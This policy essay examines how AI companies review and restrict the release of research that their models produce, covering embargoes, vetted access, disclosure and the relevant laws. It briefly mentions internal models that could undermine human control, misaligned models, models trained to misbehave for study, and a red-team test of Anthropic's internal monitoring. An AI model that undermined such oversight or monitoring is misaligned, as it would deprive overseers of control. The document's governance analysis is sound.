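Better estimates would need data on failed attacks as well as successful ones. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, reports that a group of 21 leading cryptographers has asked AI companies which attacks their models have tried, which systems withstood them, and how much computing power and research effort went into each. A cipher that survived a million dollars' worth of attempts by the best unreleased model is probably safe from criminals with a weaker one. With enough of this data, analysts could estimate how often a search finds a severe weakness and how much computing power and effort that takes.

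## Reviewing and restricting what is released

In August 2026 OpenAI was much more cautious about releasing Astra than about publishing the model's mathematics. It published ten of Astra's results at the start of the month, including the one in lattice cryptography. Two weeks later it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI's published safety framework explains how the company tests a model before release, but the company does not seem to have published a similar procedure for papers.

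Anthropic's risk report from the same month describes an internal model, Model 2, which staff use "heavily" for coding and generating data. Anthropic has no plans to release it, so pre-release tests can't protect the public from anything dangerous it writes, and someone would have to check its outputs instead. The company was also less confident than in earlier reports about what the model can do, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

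### What the companies' own rules cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, recommends that developers show that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Both routes involve access to the model, so neither covers a terrorist who learns something from a published paper. The policy's main text also has no rule on publishing what internal models produce. Adding "or via published research" to the recommendation would formally close the gap, though companies might find it hard to show that they met the new standard.

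The policy also treats internal and public models differently. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for biological, chemical or other major risks. An internal model requires an analysis only if it poses greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Anthropic's tests for automated research currently cover only AI research, so an internal model that had improved only at biology might not require one.

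Anthropic has detailed rules for publishing its own risk reports. It may remove passages to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, but it has to disclose each deletion and try to justify it briefly. In the risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had shown the deleted text to an internal team and would show it to some outside reviewers, who would all comment on whether the deletions were appropriate. The company could use much the same procedure for a paper on cryptography.

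OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks focus on similar dangers. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's requirement that safeguards withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models, and Google's concern that internal models could undermine human control. The 2025 versions of both frameworks set thresholds for model capabilities and describe how to protect a model that reaches them, but neither seems to include a test for research papers.

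Google DeepMind reportedly restricts its papers, but for commercial reasons. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

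In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind held back some work that showed Google's models performing poorly and some that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the dispute, DeepMind replied that its review process spares staff from working on papers they can't publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. So a large AI company can review its papers and still publish most of them, but the review can also keep findings that embarrass the company from being published.

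### Ways to release part of a result

A review for misuse differs from ordinary peer review because a correct result may be more dangerous than a mistaken one. The reviewer could start by asking whether the result affects anything that people use or could build. Most mathematics does not, and the company can publish it. If a result does, the reviewer has to estimate how soon outsiders would get it anyway, who could act on a warning and how long they would need. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop publication and should have no stake in the paper's success.

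The simplest restriction is a delay. The previous section estimated that the outputs of a model four months ahead of every public one could give a lead of at most about seven months in general and ten or eleven in cybersecurity. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's would cut those maximums to roughly one month in general and four or five in cybersecurity. Applying the embargo to every paper would be a poor way to deal with a few dangerous ones, because honest researchers would also have to wait six months.

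A company can also release a result in stages. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, each larger than the last, and watched for misuse in between. Staged release is harder with a proof, which has no smaller version to release first. Some attack programs do have one, such as Anthropic's code for attacking HAWK, which works only on the practice version of the scheme.

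Telling affected people before publishing gives them time to prepare. Anthropic did this with HAWK's designers, and the software industry does it through its 90-day convention. Both depend on knowing whom to tell. For new biological threats, Anthropic promises in its policy to identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Officials may then have time to prepare before the details become public.

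Companies can sometimes announce a result and prove they have it while keeping the method secret. Suppose a company says it can forge signatures in a scheme that banks use. An outside cryptographer could create a fresh key pair, give the company only the public key and ask it to sign a message of the cryptographer's choice. A valid signature would show that the attack works without revealing how. This test would not have worked for the AES attack, which nobody can run in full. It also doesn't give other cryptographers the method, which they need to judge whether related schemes are vulnerable.

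Publishing a method but withholding its code gives limited protection. It hinders people who can't write the code themselves, but many of them can now ask a public AI model to write it from the paper. The protection will weaken as those models improve, so reviewers should assume that a clear description of a method will soon be about as useful as the code.

### Vetted readers: a case from biology

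Biologists have tried letting everyone read a paper while giving the sensitive data only to approved people. One example is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers, led by a group at Microsoft, studied whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders could recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, the team told suppliers and governments about the weaknesses they had found and helped to develop improved screening software.

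The paper presents the findings but omits some data and code that could have helped someone evade the screening. The team gave this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The material is divided into tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers requesting access must give their name, institution and intended use. Experts review each request, and approved researchers must accept conditions on how they use the material.

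The arrangement also has to last. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep running the service, and the arrangement provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for transferring the material if IBBIS can no longer manage it. Without these measures, a scientist might find in ten years that nobody had the authority to grant access.

The most useful feature for AI companies may be that an outside organisation handles the requests. If OpenAI decided who could read its withheld papers, it could refuse a competitor or a critic and call the decision a safety measure, which IBBIS has less reason to do.

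Restricting access to approved readers works better for data than for ideas. An approved reader can keep a large dataset on a secure computer, but will remember a short mathematical trick and might mention it to a colleague. Approval also takes time and tends to favour people at well-known institutions. An independent programmer who maintains an important piece of software may need the information more than a professor does, but look less trustworthy on an application form.

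Arrangements for restricted sharing should exist before anyone needs them, as an earlier attempt shows. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu omit details that could help someone reproduce the experiments. Officials struggled to find a practical way to give those details only to people who needed them. In 2012 the board reconsidered and supported publishing revised versions in full.

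US policy on biological research with dangerous uses also relies heavily on public funding. Under a federal policy that took effect in May 2025, funded institutions must identify such research early and agree on a plan for reducing the risks, which can cover how they communicate the results. An executive order issued the day before the policy took effect directed officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and strengthen enforcement. The order also called for a strategy on dangerous experiments that receive no federal money. The funding rules would hardly apply to an AI company that used its own money, ran no laboratory and published a model's biological research.

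### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most explicit laws on internal AI models. Their nearly identical texts require large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send regulators a confidential summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The EU's AI Act is less explicit about them, and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would mainly control external release.

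| Law or bill | Internal use | What regulators learn | Published outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Quarterly risk summaries, and serious incidents within 15 days | No specific rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered if the model has a link to New York | The same summaries, and incidents within 72 hours; developers must also register | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covered | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports once a model is on the market | Possibly covered if used in the EU |
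| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers must provide code, data and weights on request | Only what regulators know to ask for | No specific rule |

Whether the Californian law covers research outputs depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and must involve the model doing one of a few listed things. One is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a lawyer could argue that a model gives such help through a paper it wrote. Another is carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition probably excludes an attack planned by a criminal who has read the model's paper, because a human is in charge.

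The definition also excludes information that people could already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is close to asking whether the output gives anyone a lead. A company voluntarily assessing its papers could use the same test, though it would also need to estimate how long the lead would last.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to mentioning research outputs. It applies to companies outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives the example of a foreign company whose internal model does AI research abroad and whose European staff use the results. By the same reasoning, the law might apply when a laboratory in Paris uses a paper written by an American company's internal model. Even then, it would regulate the AI system and would not require anybody to check the paper for misuse.

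The AI Act exempts models and systems, "including their output", that developers built and use solely for scientific research. Companies might invoke this exemption, but Pistillo reads it narrowly because the act separately covers research aimed at products. The act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a definition of scientific research from European chemicals law, where it means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The closest equivalent in AI would be small experiments that are not meant to improve a product. A general-purpose model that also writes a company's code would not qualify for the exemption.

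On this reading, the exemption would cover models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study misbehavior, even though criminals could misuse the training instructions. The exemption may still be sensible, since these experiments are usually small and regulation could discourage them. But it means the act's coverage depends little on how dangerous an output is.

Models used only in internal processes may also be exempt, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Proving a theorem might qualify, but helping to train the next commercial model probably would not.

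### Gaps in the laws and proposals to fill them

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in laws that cover companies' internal use of AI models. First, the boundaries are unclear. SB 53 and RAISE require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Second, assessments go out of date. A company might assess a model in January and retrain it a little every day in February, without any single change being large enough to report. Third, regulators can't easily find out which internal models exist, so they may not know what to ask about.

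OpenAI published 722 papers in one batch. From a summary sent up to three months later, regulators could only learn about the release after it had happened. Someone has to review results before publication to make it safer.

But published outputs also reduce the third problem. Kwon and Casper write that internal use produces none of the signals that regulators get from a public product, such as user reports and independent tests. Published research is one such signal. If a company announces a proof that no public model could have found, regulators learn that the company has a stronger model and can ask about it. A law that discouraged publication could leave regulators knowing less.

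Even when regulators know what to ask, SB 53 and RAISE entitle them only to summaries, which they cannot independently check. Kwon and Casper point out that, by comparison, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans and results before they can sell a drug.

Proposals from 2026 would give regulators more detail. Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally. The report would cover the means, motive and opportunity for harm by the model and by employees. The sections on employees would be confidential so that they don't help a disloyal employee. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

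Both proposals could be extended to research outputs without much change. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Companies could report the same figure for the papers, code and datasets they publish, along with how many they delayed or withheld for safety reasons. A criminal would learn little from those numbers, but they would help outsiders distinguish a company that looks for dangerous results and finds none from one that doesn't look.

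Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have a voluntary arrangement with the White House. In early December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards would be a good place to require a misuse review before publication, and the auditors could check that it took place.

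### Export rules and published information

American export law can make it easier to publish a method openly than to share it with a few foreign specialists. The Export Administration Regulations control technology that has both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence to give some technical information to a foreigner, even one who works in the United States. But the regulations generally stop applying to unclassified information once anyone can get it without restriction, for instance from a journal or a public website, though some encryption software is an exception.

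A company that found a dangerous method and wanted to share it only with vetted experts in several countries might need licences for some of them. It could post the method online without a licence, because published research is exempt. The exemption is reasonable, since scientists could hardly work if every paper needed a licence. But a government that wants companies to use restricted sharing would have to make it at least as easy as publication, perhaps with a standing licence for approved organisations.

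The US government also has little power to stop a publication. In 1979 it got a court order to prevent the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It had unusually strong grounds, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design no matter who produces it. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. No similar law would cover most of the dangerous results that AI models might produce, so for now the decision to publish rests mostly with the companies.

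### The costs of holding research back

Withholding research can leave defenders exposed. If a company doesn't disclose a weakness in an encryption system, banks will keep installing the system, and each new installation adds to the cost of replacing it later. Telling selected defenders first reduces the harm but does not eliminate it, because nobody has a complete list of who uses a common piece of software. If others are likely to find a weakness soon, a short delay in publication with a fixed end date is usually safer than an indefinite one.

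Restricting publication may also slow science. The head of the AI company Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, The Next Web reported. According to Berkowitz, one DeepMind researcher thought the company would be unlikely today to publish something like the original transformer paper from Google, its parent company. Google's competitors also rely on the transformer, so withholding a paper like that could cause an enormous loss that nobody would know about.

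This is a strong objection to commercial secrecy but a weaker one to misuse reviews. Such a review would delay very few papers, since most have no obvious harmful use. The transformer paper would probably have passed, because in 2017 few reviewers would have predicted what people would build with it. The greater danger is that a company will set up a review for safety and then use it to protect its business.

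When a company keeps its results secret, fewer people also check them. A cryptographer outside Anthropic confirmed the HAWK attack within hours because Anthropic had released the program. A mistake in a withheld result may go unnoticed for years, and the company may train later models on it. Vetted outside readers can do some of the checking, but a small group will miss errors that a larger one would catch.

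Companies are poor judges of their own work even when they are honest. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion about how well Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Most of its tests had become too easy to be informative. A company assessing a new result in biology or cryptography may have even fewer qualified people to ask, and those people may have done the research themselves.

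Outside review is the obvious remedy, and some evidence suggests that it works. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review, and METR expected the company to revise its public report afterwards. Charnock and colleagues report that, in a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Reviewers who see confidential material can find problems that readers of the public version would miss.

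So far, though, companies have a lot of control over when outsiders can review their risk reports. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. The trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request a review since April, according to Anthropic (2026), but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomes the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but points out that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

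The volume of research is a more practical obstacle, but reviewing OpenAI's 372 groups of results for misuse would take far less time than checking the proofs, because the reviewer can assume that each result is correct and ask only what someone could do with it. One specialist spending half an hour on each group could finish a first pass in under five weeks.

AI models could shorten that further. In an invented example, a model screens the 372 groups, catches nine dangerous results out of ten and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If one group is dangerous, people would have about 20 to examine closely. Because the model misses one dangerous result in ten, a company that released a batch like this every month would still publish about one a year. A model may also be worst at noticing kinds of danger it has not seen before.

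Some research would pass any reasonable review and later turn out to be dangerous. Reviewers had no good reason to stop van Gent and Pulles's 2025 paper on HAWK, but Mythos Preview built on it the next year to break the scheme. If the two researchers had kept their proof secret, HAWK might have survived the competition, and someone might have found the weakness only after people had started to rely on it.
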